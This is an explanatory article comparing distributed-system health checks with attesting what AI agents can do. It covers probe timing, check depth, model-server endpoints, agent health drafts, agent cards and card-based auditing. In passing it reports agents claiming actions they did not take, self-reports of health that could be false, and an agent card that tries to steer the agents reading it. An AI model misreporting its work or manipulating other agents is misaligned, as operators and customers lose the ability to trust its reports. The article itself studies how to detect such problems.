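# Health checks in distributed systems as a model for attesting what AI agents can do

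## Health probes, AI agents and capability attestation

A health check, or probe, is a small test that a monitoring program runs repeatedly to decide whether a piece of software is working. Operators of large websites use these checks to restart servers that have hung and to direct visitors away from servers that cannot respond. Since 2023, developers have proposed similar checks for AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. Some proposed checks test only whether the agent responds. Others try to test how well the agent does its job, which health checks for web servers never had to do.

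### Replaceable copies and the three Kubernetes probes

A busy service usually runs as many identical copies of one program, spread across several machines, and a load balancer sends each request to one of the copies. More copies can handle more traffic, and if one fails, the others carry on while a replacement starts. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), an account of breakdowns in Microsoft's Azure cloud, pointed out that spare components are useful only when the system can detect quickly and reliably that a component is failing.

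Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running such services, uses probes to check each copy. Each copy runs in a container, a package that holds the program and the files it needs. A small program on every machine, the kubelet, can probe a container by running a command inside it, opening a network connection to it, or sending it a request. For an ordinary web request, any status code from 200 to 399 counts as a pass, and the kubelet ignores the rest of the reply.

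The project's reference page, Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, describes three kinds of probe, each with its own consequence.

The startup probe tests whether the program has finished starting. Kubernetes doesn't run the liveness and readiness probes until the startup probe has passed once, so a program isn't killed just because it starts slowly. An example in Kubernetes' *Configure Liveness, Readiness and Startup Probes* runs the startup probe every 10 seconds and allows 30 failures, which gives the program five minutes to start. If it hasn't started by then, the kubelet kills the container and, under the usual restart policy, starts it again.

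The liveness probe tests whether a program can still make progress. It typically detects deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, so the process still exists but does nothing. If a container fails the probe, the system restarts it. Restarting is crude, but programs that run for a long time often drift into broken states that only a restart will clear.

The readiness probe tests whether the container can take requests now. If it fails, Kubernetes removes the container from the load balancer's list but leaves it running, and puts it back once a later probe passes. This suits a program that is still loading data, has briefly lost its database connection, or has more work than it can handle. An overloaded copy can recover if requests stop arriving, whereas restarting it loses its work and shifts its load to the other copies. *Signalling Health for Improved Kubernetes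 Microservice Availability* (Roberts, Archibald and Trinder, 2025) surveyed six systems of this type and found that two of them, Docker Swarm and Amazon's ECS, use one kind of check to decide both whether to restart a container and whether to send it requests.

All three probes are optional, and Kubernetes treats a missing probe as a passed one.

### How long a dead server keeps its traffic

By default, the kubelet sends a probe every 10 seconds, waits 1 second for a response, and acts after three failures in a row. A single success is enough for the container to count as healthy again.

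Suppose a copy passes its readiness probe at second 0 and hangs at second 4. The probe sent at second 10 gets no answer and times out at second 11. The next two time out at seconds 21 and 31, and only then does Kubernetes stop the traffic, 27 seconds after the hang. Roberts and colleagues give the average as a formula:

T ≈ (N − ½) × I + L

The average time to detect a hung server is T = (N − ½)I + L, where N is the number of consecutive failures required, I is the interval between probes, and L is the time one probe takes. The formula subtracts half an interval because a server hangs, on average, midway between two probes. With the defaults of N = 3 and I = 10 seconds, and a hung server that uses up the whole 1-second timeout, T is 2.5 × 10 + 1 = 26 seconds. Detection takes about 21 seconds if the server hangs just before a probe and about 31 if it hangs just after one. If ten copies share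 100 requests a second evenly, the hung one receives about 260 requests in 26 seconds.

When a program crashes, the software running the container reports the exit, and Kubernetes restarts the program without waiting for a probe. The 26-second delay occurs when a process is still running but doesn't answer.

Roberts and colleagues tested faster probing on SockShop, a demonstration web shop. With SockShop's standard settings (a probe every 3 seconds, action after three failures), detection should have taken 7.7 seconds by the formula but took 8.7 in the experiment, probably because the failure always occurred early in an interval. With a probe every second and action after one failure, detection took 0.7 seconds, but these settings also marked healthy containers as failed, which cut the service's availability by 4%. Recovery can take longer than detection. Under the standard settings, a restarted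 container waited about three minutes for traffic, which is consistent with the long delay before its first readiness probe.

Operators often use the same lightweight test for the liveness and readiness probes and give the liveness probe a higher failure threshold. A failing instance then stops receiving traffic first and is killed only if the failures continue.

### The fail-stop assumption

Health checks rest on the assumption that a component either works or stops. Computer scientists call such a component fail-stop. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) defined a fail-stop processor as one that halts automatically on any internal failure, before the effects of the failure become visible. In Schneider's definition in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, other processors can also detect that it has halted.

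A probe diagnoses a fail-stop component almost perfectly, because the component answers only while it is working. But both papers treat fail-stop behaviour as a target that engineers have to approximate, and ordinary software often misses it. Huang and colleagues call the assumption that components are fail-stop overly simple. They attribute most cloud incidents in their experience to gray failure, a partial fault that is visible to the application but not to the failure detector. They also point to a related assumption that a simple measure such as a reboot will fix the component.

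Operators accept both assumptions because many failures do make a process stop responding, and a restart does fix many of those. Whether the assumptions also hold for agents depends on what an agent is.

### What counts as the agent

An agent is a language model together with the prompt, tools, permissions and software that let it carry out tasks. The harness is the software around the model that manages its context, tools and settings. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness turns the plan into an action, and the result goes back to the model. The study distinguishes the harness, which runs this loop, from the "scaffold", which supplies tools and memory, but "harness" commonly covers both.

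The definition matters because people tend to talk about an agent's ability as if it belonged to the model alone. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that a test of an agent always tests the model and the harness together. The computing resources available to the agent can also change the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared setups with different amounts of computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and found a gap of 6 percentage points between the best- and worst-supplied setups. The scores of leading models on such benchmarks often differ by less than that.

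In an invented example, an online shop uses a customer-service agent in its chat window. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, applies the shop's refund policy, and issues the refund. The model comes from an AI laboratory. The prompt contains the refund policy, which allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and requires a human to decide anything above $100. The tools are an order lookup and a payment call. The permissions let the agent pay out up to $100 by itself, and the harness passes messages and results back and forth. If the shop changes any of these five parts, it has a different agent, and test results from before the change describe the old one.

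### Running, ready and capable

A liveness check tests whether the refund agent is running, and it works almost the same way as it does for other services. The harness process should respond, and the agent's loop should be advancing. An agent stuck on an order lookup that never returns is much like a deadlocked web server, and restarting it is a sensible response.

To take work now, the agent needs connections to the model, the order database and the payment system, valid credentials for each, and room for one more conversation. If the payment system is down, the shop should send customers to the human queue until payments return, and leave the agent running. A web engineer would recognise this check too.

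The third check measures how often the agent handles refund requests correctly. Suppose the agent refunds an order that was delivered 45 days ago, which is too late under the refund policy. The lookup and payment succeed, the reply is polite and quick, every status code is 200, and the other two checks pass throughout. To find the error, somebody has to know the policy and compare it with the refund.

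The agent's own writing is poor evidence on that point. Anthropic's guide separates the transcript, which records what an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. A flight-booking agent can say it has booked the flight when the database holds no reservation. The guide sketches a test for a refund task in which a program checks that the refund exists, that the agent verified the customer's identity first, and that the amount was no more than $100, while a second language model grades the tone and the explanation.

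An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next, so the question has to be how often it succeeds. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability in the narrow sense, meaning success under given conditions, from reliability, meaning success across repeated trials, and they think reliability matters more in many settings. The probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task is usually called pass^k, and it falls quickly as k grows. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of single attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts (0.75³).

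The question also has to specify a class of task. Reid and colleagues describe the abilities of language-model agents as jagged, high in some domains and lower in others, with results that can shift when a prompt changes by a few words. A good record on single-item refunds may be weak evidence that an agent can handle an order with three items, a discount code and one return.

A capability attestation is an answer to this last question that others can rely on. It is a verifiable statement by a named party that a specified agent performs a specified class of task at a stated level. For the shop, it might state that a named testing firm gave version 12 of the refund agent 500 requests for refunds under $100, and that the agent handled 97% of them correctly. The relying party is whoever decides to give the agent work on the basis of that statement. If the shop bought the agent from a vendor,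 the shop is the relying party, and it cannot see most of what the vendor saw during development. A signature can protect the statement against tampering, but it doesn't show that the 97% is right.

"Attestation" also has an older, narrower meaning in computer security, and recent writing on agents uses both meanings. In the simulated system of *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the attestation step compares the running model, the tools and a fingerprint of the system prompt with approved versions, and blocks the agent from running if anything differs. This check confirms which agent is running, but not whether it is good at a task such as handling refunds.

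### Who has borrowed the idea

In *Proposal*, an October 2023 post on the public issue tracker of the Agent Protocol, the developer jakedoublev (2023) asked for liveness and readiness checks modeled on those in Kubernetes. The protocol was an early attempt at a common interface for agents. jakedoublev wrote that developers using it learned an agent had a problem only when a real task returned a bad response, and they could not tell whether the agent had failed to start or the code around it had a bug. The proposed check was a single web address that would report healthy or unhealthy, so that each agent builder would not invent a different one.

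It also immediately raised the difficult question of whether an agent that relies on a single language model and loses the connection has lost a dependency or is dead. For a web server, the line between the program and its dependencies is usually clear. jakedoublev leaned towards calling such an agent dead, and expected the distinction to matter more once one agent coordinated several models. When another participant suggested including health in a planned page of information about the agent, jakedoublev wanted to keep the two separate, arguing that a description of an agent is different from its health.

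The proposals of 2026 are more elaborate. In OpenIntent's *RFC-0016* (2026), the server doesn't poll the agent. Instead, the agent sends a "heartbeat" message every 30 seconds. The server marks the agent unhealthy after 90 seconds of silence and dead after 300, at which point other agents can take over its tasks. *RFC-0016* is meant to solve the problem of "ghost agents", where a coordinator hands work to an agent that has crashed and can't tell for minutes or hours whether it is dead or just slow. OpenIntent also lets agents register capabilities as tags, such as "billing", but the tags are self-declared. A coordinator that searches for a billing agent gets the active agents whose builders gave them that tag.

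According to *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for shared agent infrastructure, passing a liveness check shows that the process can respond, but not that its dependencies work. A service that passes a readiness check can receive requests, though a trial registration or a trial search for agents might still fail. In *Agent Health State*, Liang (2026) similarly notes that a ping shows only that a process is running, and proposes a fuller report. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the industry body that hosts Kubernetes, applies standard scaling advice to agent workloads in its *cloud native agentic standards* (2026), but notes that the advice does not extend to the tooling agents use to reach tools and each other.

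Two other borrowings from health checks measure quality directly. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) uses "readiness" to mean fitness for release. Its system combines task success, policy compliance, cost, response time and other measures into a weighted score, and blocks a release that scores too low. In tests on a ticket-routing task, it consistently rejected unsafe versions of the prompt. Maiorano concludes that readiness is not a single metric. The shared word can mislead, because a Kubernetes engineer who hears that an agent is "ready" will think of a state that can change every ten seconds.

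Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft specification, borrows the most from site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of running services to measured targets. It sets default targets of 99.5% for task success over 30 days, 99.9% for choosing the right tool over 7 days, and 100% for compliance with policy. The failures a target allows are its "error budget", and an operator who has used it up can freeze new releases or cut the agent off. With a 99.5% target, a refund agent that handles 1,000 requests a day can get five wrong every day and still meet it.

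### The case for borrowing and the case for doubt

The simplest argument for borrowing health checks is that agents are services. The refund agent runs on a server, needs a database, and will fail for the same reasons as any other program. Existing health checks can show whether it is up, and the 2023 request was for little more than that.

A better argument for the model is that health checking involves habits that agent testing often lacks. Each health check is tied to a decision made in advance, such as restarting the program or withholding its traffic. A benchmark score usually has no decision attached, so people can carry on as before whatever the result. Health checks also run repeatedly, whereas a test before release measures the agent only once. Some agent developers already work in a similar way. Anthropic recommends that once an agent does well on a set of hard tasks, the team should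 turn them into a regression suite, run it continuously, and expect a pass rate near 100%, so that a drop signals that something has broken. Such a suite is effectively a health check, though it has longer intervals between runs and is more expensive to run. The error budget also carries over well, because operators who use one accept that some failures will happen and count them.

The fail-stop assumption, that a failed component halts, may not hold for AI agents. An agent that misreads the refund policy keeps issuing refunds, and its replies look the same as before. Restarting and rerouting are also less effective. Restarting a web server clears a bad state, and rerouting finds a copy that does not share it, but ten copies of the refund agent have the same model and prompt, so if one misreads the 30-day rule, the rest probably do too.

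A status code shows unambiguously whether a health probe passed, but people can disagree about whether an agent passed a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, in a flight-booking test, found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for. The test marked it as a failure. Anthropic's engineers thought the solution was better for the user, but an airline might consider it a failure too. A shop that loses money through loopholes in its refund policy would want to know that an agent can find and use them.

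Requiring three failures in a row works for a server that fails every probe once it hangs. An agent that gets one refund in ten wrong will fail three independent tests in a row only about once in a thousand tries, so the rule would almost never catch it. A web server that has just answered one request will also very likely answer the next, whereas an agent's correct refund for a broken kettle is weaker evidence that it can handle a three-item order with a discount code.

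These doubts matter more for some tasks than others. A refund is recorded as a row in a payments database, and a program can compare that row with the policy in a fraction of a second. Reid and colleagues observe that agents do best in software engineering, where programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly, and struggle most where such checks are missing, as in law, where only a qualified practitioner can judge the work. The analogy is therefore much easier to apply to the refund agent than to an agent that drafts contracts.

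## How deep a health check goes

The simplest health check only tests whether a server accepts a connection. A more thorough one might write to the disk, query the database, or run a complete request through the program. Engineers call a check shallow if it only tests for a reply, and deep if it tests real work or dependencies. Deeper checks detect more faults, but they use more resources and fail more often for reasons unrelated to the server being tested.

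*Implementing health checks*, an article in the Amazon Builders' Library by David Yanacek, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), sorts health checks into four levels of depth: liveness checks, local checks, dependency checks, and comparison of each server with its peers. "Liveness" here refers only to depth. In Kubernetes, a liveness probe is any probe whose failure leads to a restart, and an operator could attach a restart to a check at any level.

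### Liveness and local checks

A liveness check opens a connection to the server, or sends a trivial web request and checks for a 200 response. It uses almost no resources and detects crashed programs and machines that have dropped off the network. AWS's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* counts the built-in status checks on its virtual machines as liveness checks, and warns that they don't monitor the software, the operating system or the file system inside the machine. A web server with a full disk can keep passing a liveness check while it fails to save any orders.

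A local check examines resources that belong to one server. *Health Checks and Readiness*, a guide to system design, lists a writable disk, live critical threads and working decryption as examples. These checks take little computing time, but an engineer has to think of each fault in advance and write a test for it. A failure is usually easy to interpret. If one of ten servers can't write to its disk, the fault is in that server, and the other nine can take its traffic. This reasoning sometimes fails, because servers that started on the same day and write logs at the same rate may all fill their disks on the same day.

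### Dependency checks and the shared database

A dependency check tests whether a server can use the systems it relies on, such as a database, a cache or another service. It catches some faults that local checks miss. For example, a server with an expired database password can't serve customers, even if its process is running and its disk is fine.

A health check that queries a database is risky when all the servers share that database. Suppose ten copies of a shop's website each have a readiness check that runs a small database query and allows one second for the answer. The query normally takes 20 milliseconds, but on a busy evening the database slows down and it takes 1.5 seconds, so all ten checks time out. With the Kubernetes defaults, every copy fails three checks in a row within about 31 seconds, and the load balancer has no copy left to send requests to. The website was slow before,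 but now customers can't use it at all, even to read the delivery terms, a page that doesn't need the database.

Including a shared database in every server's health check can undo the protection that spare servers provide. If ten servers each failed 1% of the time, independently of one another, all ten would be down together only 10⁻²⁰ of the time. But if every server's check includes a database that is slow 1% of the time, all ten are out of service together 1% of the time, as if there were only one server.

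Engineers at the software company Cloudsoft had an application server whose health check depended on a database connection (*Consequences of bad health checks in AWS Application Load Balancer*). When the database responded too slowly, the check failed and the load balancer removed the application server, even though the server itself was fine.

Dependency checks also put load on the dependency. A thousand servers that each query a database every 10 seconds add 100 queries a second, even when the database is already overloaded.

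AWS's advice on depth varies. Its *Failure Management* recommends deep checks that cover the dependencies an application needs to work. Cui's *Amazon Builders' Library in Focus #6*, which summarizes a more cautious AWS article by Yanacek, describes a setup in which the load balancer uses only liveness and local checks. A separate monitoring system runs the dependency checks and can remove only a limited number of servers. This seems the better default, because one failed dependency check is ambiguous. If one server in ten can't reach the database, the fault probably lies with that server, but if all ten can't, it probably lies with the database, and removing servers won't help. A single server's check can't distinguish these cases, but a monitoring system that collects all ten results can.

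Language-model services have the same problem. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from applications to many models. According to LiteLLM's *Health Checks*, its readiness check returns an error when the gateway has a database configured and can't reach it, which takes that copy of the gateway out of service. Operators can change a setting to keep the gateway serving without the database, so they have to decide whether the database is essential, which the shop in the example never did.

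### The path of a real request

A customer's request waits in a queue, gets a worker thread, runs through the application's code and often reaches the database. A health check can't detect faults in the steps it skips. If a small separate program answers the checks, a pass mainly shows that this program works.

A health check that follows the real path can fail because of a slow database, as Cloudsoft found when it tried to repair its check. Cloudsoft first added a new address, `/alive`, that didn't touch the database. The check still failed because customers' requests, waiting on the slow database, had used up all the worker threads, and the health check was queued behind them. The next step was to give health checks their own threads. That keeps a server in service when its database is slow, but the check can no longer detect that the ordinary threads are full.

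The right depth depends on what a failed check triggers. A check that can remove a server within seconds should probably avoid the shared queue. An outside monitor that alerts an engineer can safely send requests along the full path, because a false alarm would distract the engineer but leave the servers running.

### Comparing a server with its peers

At Yanacek's last level, a monitor compares servers that do the same work and looks for one with more errors, unusual response times or an old version of the code. This check doesn't need a list of faults, so it can catch ones nobody anticipated.

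Comparing servers is especially useful for catching one that returns errors quickly, which Cui's summary calls a "black hole". Suppose a load balancer keeps the same number of requests open on each of ten servers. Healthy servers take 100 milliseconds per request, and a broken one returns an error in 5 milliseconds. The broken server finishes 20 requests for every one that a healthy server finishes, so it receives 20 of every 29 requests, or 69% of the traffic. It may pass a liveness check because it responds quickly, but comparing its error rate with those of the other servers shows the fault at once.

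Comparing servers with one another works only if they do similar work and get enough traffic to compare. It misses any fault that all of them share. If an engineer releases the same bug to all ten servers in a group, each looks normal compared with the other nine.

### Health endpoints of model servers

A model server is a program that loads a language model onto graphics processors and answers requests for text. Most have a health endpoint, a web address reserved for checks, but the amount of work a check does varies by product.

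vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, handles web requests in one process and runs the model in another, called the engine. According to its source code, `/health` returns 503 if the engine is known to be dead and 200 otherwise. The check generates no text, so an engine that has stalled without crashing could presumably still pass. Some vLLM servers, which only prepare inputs and have no engine, always return 200.

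*V1 Engine child process dies unnoticed; check_health() is a no-op*, a June 2025 thread on vLLM's forum, reported that the health check in the newer version of the engine did nothing. Health requests never reached the engine, so the check couldn't detect when it ran out of memory and died. The web process could then hang and keep sending work to a dead connection.

SGLang, another open-source model server, goes further. Each request to `/health` makes the model generate one token, a short fragment of text, according to SGLang's *Native API*. The check therefore exercises both the model and the graphics processor. A probe every 10 seconds uses 8,640 tokens a day, which is negligible for a busy server. Operators can turn the generation off, and the same address then returns 200 without running the model. Anyone relying on a healthy result would need to know whether generation was on.

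NVIDIA's Dynamo, which runs models across many machines, uses customers' traffic as evidence of health and sends a test only when traffic stops. NVIDIA's *Health Checks* says that Dynamo sends a small request called a canary after a default wait of 10 seconds without successful activity, and allows 3 seconds for the response. If an engine hangs right after finishing a request, the first canary fails about 13 seconds later. The canary, which is on by default only under Kubernetes, goes through the same worker endpoint as customers' requests. A busy engine gets no canaries, which avoids the queueing problem in Cloudsoft's check. But one successful piece of a response resets the timer, even if the response never reaches the customer. NVIDIA therefore describes the result as evidence that the engine is making progress, and says it doesn't show that every request finishes.

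Other products combine checks of different depths. Qualcomm's *Check the health of microservice* describes a server that becomes unhealthy after three consecutive failures to run any one model, or when it has less than 100 megabytes of free memory. The first condition is based on the server's real work, and the second is a simple local check. NVIDIA's *vLLM Health Check (BETA)* describes an option for its Triton server, which operators have to switch on, that checks the engine on every incoming request.

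Systems also differ in how they act on the result of a health check. Deepgram's *Health checks & automatic recovery* describes how the company's speech-recognition software reports to SageMaker, Amazon's service for hosting models. SageMaker uses a single `/ping` address to decide both whether to send a machine requests and whether to replace it. Deepgram therefore reports a machine as healthy only once its models have loaded and can process requests. If the software always returned 200, the HTTP code for success, SageMaker would send requests to machines that had failed to load any models.

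Even the deepest of these checks, a one-token test, passes whether or not the token is sensible, so a server that has loaded the wrong model can pass it indefinitely.

### Hosted agents and the Model Context Protocol

Agents usually sit one layer above the model server, and their health endpoints tend to be shallower. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, for example, hosts agents for other companies. AWS's *HTTP protocol contract* requires each agent to provide a `/ping` address to verify that the agent is "operational and ready to handle requests". The contract requires only a status code and a short message in response, not a test of the agent's work.

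AgentCore also hosts agents that use the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, a standard for communication between agents. For these, AWS's *A2A protocol contract* allows two statuses, `Healthy` and `HealthyBusy`. The second keeps a session open while the agent works in the background. Koog is a software library for building agents, and its *Package-level declarations* shows one way to produce this status. The library tracks background tasks and reports `HealthyBusy` while any are active, even if the agent is doing all of them badly.

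AWS's warning about timestamps shows that AgentCore uses the ping mainly to detect idle sessions. An agent's reply may include the time its status last changed. If a developer sends the current time on every ping instead, AgentCore treats the status as constantly changing, so the idle timeout never fires and each session stays open until it reaches its maximum lifetime. Enough of these sessions can use up the customer's quota. Developers who use AWS's software kit don't write a check, because the kit answers the ping for them.

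The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to reach tools and data, had an even simpler check. In the versions described in Model Context Protocol (2025), either side could send a ping, and the other had to return an empty response promptly. If no response came, the sender could treat the connection as stale and close it.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July 2026 revision removed the ping. Previously, a client and a server kept a session open, so it made sense to check whether the other side was still there. Now each request is independent. Model Context Protocol's *Ping*, a page for Ruby programmers, explains that the connection carrying a request already shows that the other side is live, which leaves nothing to check between requests. Anyone who wants a separate check can add one outside the protocol. For example, Grafana's *Health check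 endpoint* describes an MCP server with a `/healthz` address that confirms the server is running and accepting connections.

The revised protocol requires servers to answer a `server/discover` request by listing their supported versions, capabilities and identity. Because this answer is only a declaration, a refund tool could list "issue refund" as a capability while its connection to the payment system was broken.

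### The Agent Health State draft

Liang's *Agent Health State* is meant to provide more than a bare ping but less than a judgment about whether to use an agent. Liang submitted it in June 2026 as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no formal standing. The draft expires on 7 December 2026 unless Liang renews it, and as of 5 December it was still at its first version.

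Under the draft, every agent would publish a health report at a fixed web address, which anyone could read without logging in. The report has three main parts:

- **Health** gives a status, the time the agent was last healthy, and how long it has been running since its last restart.
- **Calibration** gives the share of requests that got a valid response, the share that got an error, typical and worst-case response times, the length of the measurement period, and the number of requests measured.
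- **Decay** gives the recent trend, the number of days since the model changed, and the date of the last update to the agent's declared capabilities.

An agent's status depends mainly on its response ratio, the share of requests that get a valid response. The agent is healthy at 0.95 or above, degraded from 0.50 up to 0.95, and unhealthy below 0.50. Very slow responses can also make it degraded, and its status is unknown if it has fewer than 10 measured requests.

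Liang defines calibration as the degree to which an agent's behavior matches its declared capabilities, but measures it by the response ratio, the fraction of requests that received a "valid (non-error) response". This ratio doesn't measure whether the responses were correct. Suppose a refund agent gets 1,000 requests in a day, 100 of them for orders that are too old to refund, and it refunds all 1,000. It has wrongly paid 100 refunds, but its response ratio is 1.0 and its status is healthy.

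The ratio can also make an agent look less healthy than it is. The draft counts status codes from 400 to 499 as errors, although these normally mean that the caller made a mistake. If the refund agent correctly turns away 60 of 1,000 callers because they lack valid credentials, its ratio falls to 0.94 and its status changes to degraded.

The recommended measurement period is 24 hours, which makes the report slow. If an agent with steady traffic starts returning errors to everyone, the ratio stays at or above 0.95 for the first 72 minutes and doesn't fall below 0.50 until after 12 hours. (The draft also counts an agent as unhealthy if it returns errors for most requests, but gives no period for that condition.) After a two-hour outage, the agent would still be reported as degraded for nearly 23 hours. By contrast, a Kubernetes readiness probe with default settings detects a hung server in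 about 26 seconds. Operators can shorten the draft's period to as little as 5 minutes, but an agent with little traffic may not receive the 10 requests it needs in that time.

Self-reporting is also a problem when the reporter can gain from lying. It is routine in ordinary services, and Millikin's *Health Checking* describes health checking as programs monitoring themselves and reporting problems to others. This works because one company usually runs both the program and the monitor and has no reason to deceive itself. The reports Liang proposes would pass between strangers, and a vendor gains business by reporting that its agent is healthy. Liang acknowledges in the draft that a compromised agent could report a false status, and tells readers not to treat "healthy" as proof of trustworthiness.

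Even an honest report leaves out requests that never reached the agent, and if the whole server is down, there is no report at all. Liang advises clients to avoid an agent that reports itself unhealthy, but to treat a failed request for the report as "unknown" and go ahead as they normally would. A client that follows this advice would avoid an agent that reports serious trouble but try to use one that is down.

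The most useful field for capability attestation may be the number of days since the model changed. A relying party could use it to check whether a test was done before the current model was introduced. But an agent can leave the field empty, and it doesn't cover changes to the prompt, tools, permissions or harness. If the shop shortened the refund period in the agent's prompt from 30 days to 14, the report wouldn't show the change.

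### How the survey counted 181,666 agents

To support the proposal, Liang reports that only 2,201 (1.2%) of 181,666 agents with public web addresses gave a valid response during monitoring over the 30 days to 7 June 2026. The draft doesn't describe what request the monitor sent, how often it tried, or what counted as valid. Those details matter because a working agent will usually reject a request in the wrong format.

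The agents came from a category in AgentRisk, a project that collects listings from public directories. *How We Index 2M+ AI Agents Across Platforms* (Agent-Risk, 2026) describes an index of about 2.16 million entries. By far the largest source is Hugging Face Spaces, where people publish small web applications, many of them demonstrations that nobody would hire to do a job. For Spaces, the post's sample code fetches the directory's record of each application but never contacts the application itself. The project classes only 0.038% of its entries as placeholders, based on signs such as empty descriptions, so a listing can evidently look genuine even when nothing behind it responds.

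Liang concedes that part of the 98.8% may come from dead links left behind when marketplaces remove a listing. The results by platform suggest another cause, since all 49 GPTs in the survey failed. GPTs are customized versions of ChatGPT that people use inside ChatGPT. They have no public endpoint for other programs to call, so a working GPT could easily fail an outside test. The platform with a 100% success rate, Meyo, contributed eight agents.

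Some websites also block automated visitors. AgentStatus' *Your Synthetic Monitor Can't Reach 64% of AI Agents* (2026) compared access to 6,228 agents from data centers and from home internet connections, and found that 3,995 were unreachable from the data centers. AgentStatus sells monitoring from home connections, so it has an interest in this result, but this kind of blocking is well known. If Liang's monitor ran in a data center, some agents it counted as unresponsive may have been serving customers normally.

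The survey is good evidence that directory listings don't reliably show which agents are available, but weak evidence about how often deployed agents fail. It includes no data on the quality of the 2,201 agents that responded.

### From a working service to a correct refund

Liveness checks carry over to agents almost unchanged, and so do local checks, such as those for free memory and valid certificates. Dependency checks carry over too, and so does their risk: a problem with one shared dependency can make every copy fail its check at once. That risk may be greater for agents, because all the copies often call the same model from the same provider. If each copy's readiness check includes that model, slow responses from the provider can take the whole fleet out of service.

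Comparison with peers works only partly for AI agents. If an update fails on one of ten copies of an agent and leaves it with last month's refund policy, that copy will approve a different share of requests from the other nine. A monitor could detect that difference, but not a misreading that all ten copies share.

None of these checks measures whether the agent does its task correctly. AgentStatus (2026) reported on 4.5 million tests of 6,259 agents in March. It found 56.6% of the agents online, but 89.2% of the test results failed every check of answer quality. An operator who looked only at uptime would have missed these failures, though the failure rate may reflect how AgentStatus wrote its quality checks as much as how the agents performed.

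The shop could send its agent a fictitious refund request for a test order that is too old to qualify, using the full path a real request would take. To catch a wrong refund, someone must write down beforehand that the agent should not issue a refund, and a program must check the payments database to see whether it did.

This kind of check also uses far more compute than a ping. At 20,000 tokens a run, a check every 10 seconds would use about 173 million tokens a day for each copy. The shop would have to run it much less often and make sure the test payments didn't move real money.

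## Testing an agent against what it says it can do

A check of an agent's abilities has to specify the kind of task being tested, whereas ten identical web servers can share one readiness check regardless of which pages visitors request.

*CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that does well on short, standalone edits but fails at long debugging jobs. Qiao's system records an agent's successes separately for each skill and context. The context covers the task's difficulty, whether its steps depend on one another, and whether it needs tools. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, a team of agents that assigned work by these records fixed 31.4% of the bugs, compared with 22.3% when it used a single score per skill.

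A single score also depends on the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose the refund agent handles 98% of single-item refunds correctly but only 60% of refunds on larger orders. If 90% of the test requests are for single items, the agent scores 94.2%. At a shop where only half the requests are for single items, it would handle 79% correctly. A capability check therefore needs a declared scope, a sample of tasks from that scope, and a separate result for each class of task.

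### What an agent card declares

The closest thing many agents have to a declared scope is the agent card, a machine-readable file that describes what the agent offers and how to reach it. In the Agent2Agent protocol, other agents can fetch the card from a standard address on the provider's website. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, count 14 fields in version 1.0 of the card, 8 of them mandatory.

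Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* shows that the card's mandatory `capabilities` field covers communication features, such as whether the agent can stream its replies. The card lists the agent's abilities under `skills`. Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description and keywords, and the provider can add example requests. The reference defines skills as behaviors the agent is "likely to succeed at", but the card has no field for the probability of success.

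Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, notes that a card also has no standard place for the conditions under which an agent's reliability changes, the evidence behind a claim, or the date when the claim expires. Mittal proposes a fuller description, in which an agent that summarizes contract clauses might declare a reliability of about 0.91 on a named benchmark of a stated size and date, lower accuracy on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens, its model version, and a validity of 30 days. The protocol allows extensions, so a provider could publish this information today, but other agents would have to know how to read it.

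Cards usually leave out the agent's tools too. Storyteq tells developers not to expect fields for tools, permissions or model selection in its agents' cards, because it controls access to tools separately.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. One advertised "94.7% accuracy" and added that its agent, Einstein, "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tools. The researchers classed this as an attempt to manipulate the agents that read the card. Their detection software flags unsupported performance figures, so it might also flag an honest provider who puts a measured success rate in the description. Signing doesn't solve this problem, because a correctly signed card can still contain false claims.

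### AgentTrust's weather agent

AgentTrust, an open-source tool from the software company Red Hat, tests an agent against its own card. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (August 2026) explains the method with a weather agent whose card lists one skill, looking up current weather conditions for cities, with the keywords "weather", "temperature" and "forecast".

AgentTrust first uses the card to write three kinds of test request:

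- In-scope probes match the declared skill, such as a question about the weather in Paris.
- Out-of-scope probes are clearly unrelated, such as a request to schedule a meeting for 2pm tomorrow. The agent should decline.
- Near-miss probes sound related but fall outside the skill. "How much snow did Boston get last winter?" is about weather, but it needs historical data.

AgentTrust sends each probe as an ordinary user message. A language model acting as a judge then scores the reply from 0 to 1, using different criteria for each kind of probe. If AgentTrust can access the agent's internal records, it also examines the trace, a log of the tools the agent called while working on the reply.

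AgentTrust builds a baseline of normal tool use from the tools the agent calls during in-scope probes. An LLM judge then decides whether each of those tools fits a declared skill, because the agent's card doesn't list the tools.

If the trace shows no violation, the judge's score stands. If the agent uses a declared tool on an out-of-scope probe, AgentTrust halves the score. The score drops to zero if the agent calls an undeclared tool, or if it answers from the model's training alone when the baseline shows it should have used a tool. A single call to an undeclared tool, on any probe, also sets the whole agent's trust score to zero. Red Hat reasons that such a call makes all the other scores untrustworthy.

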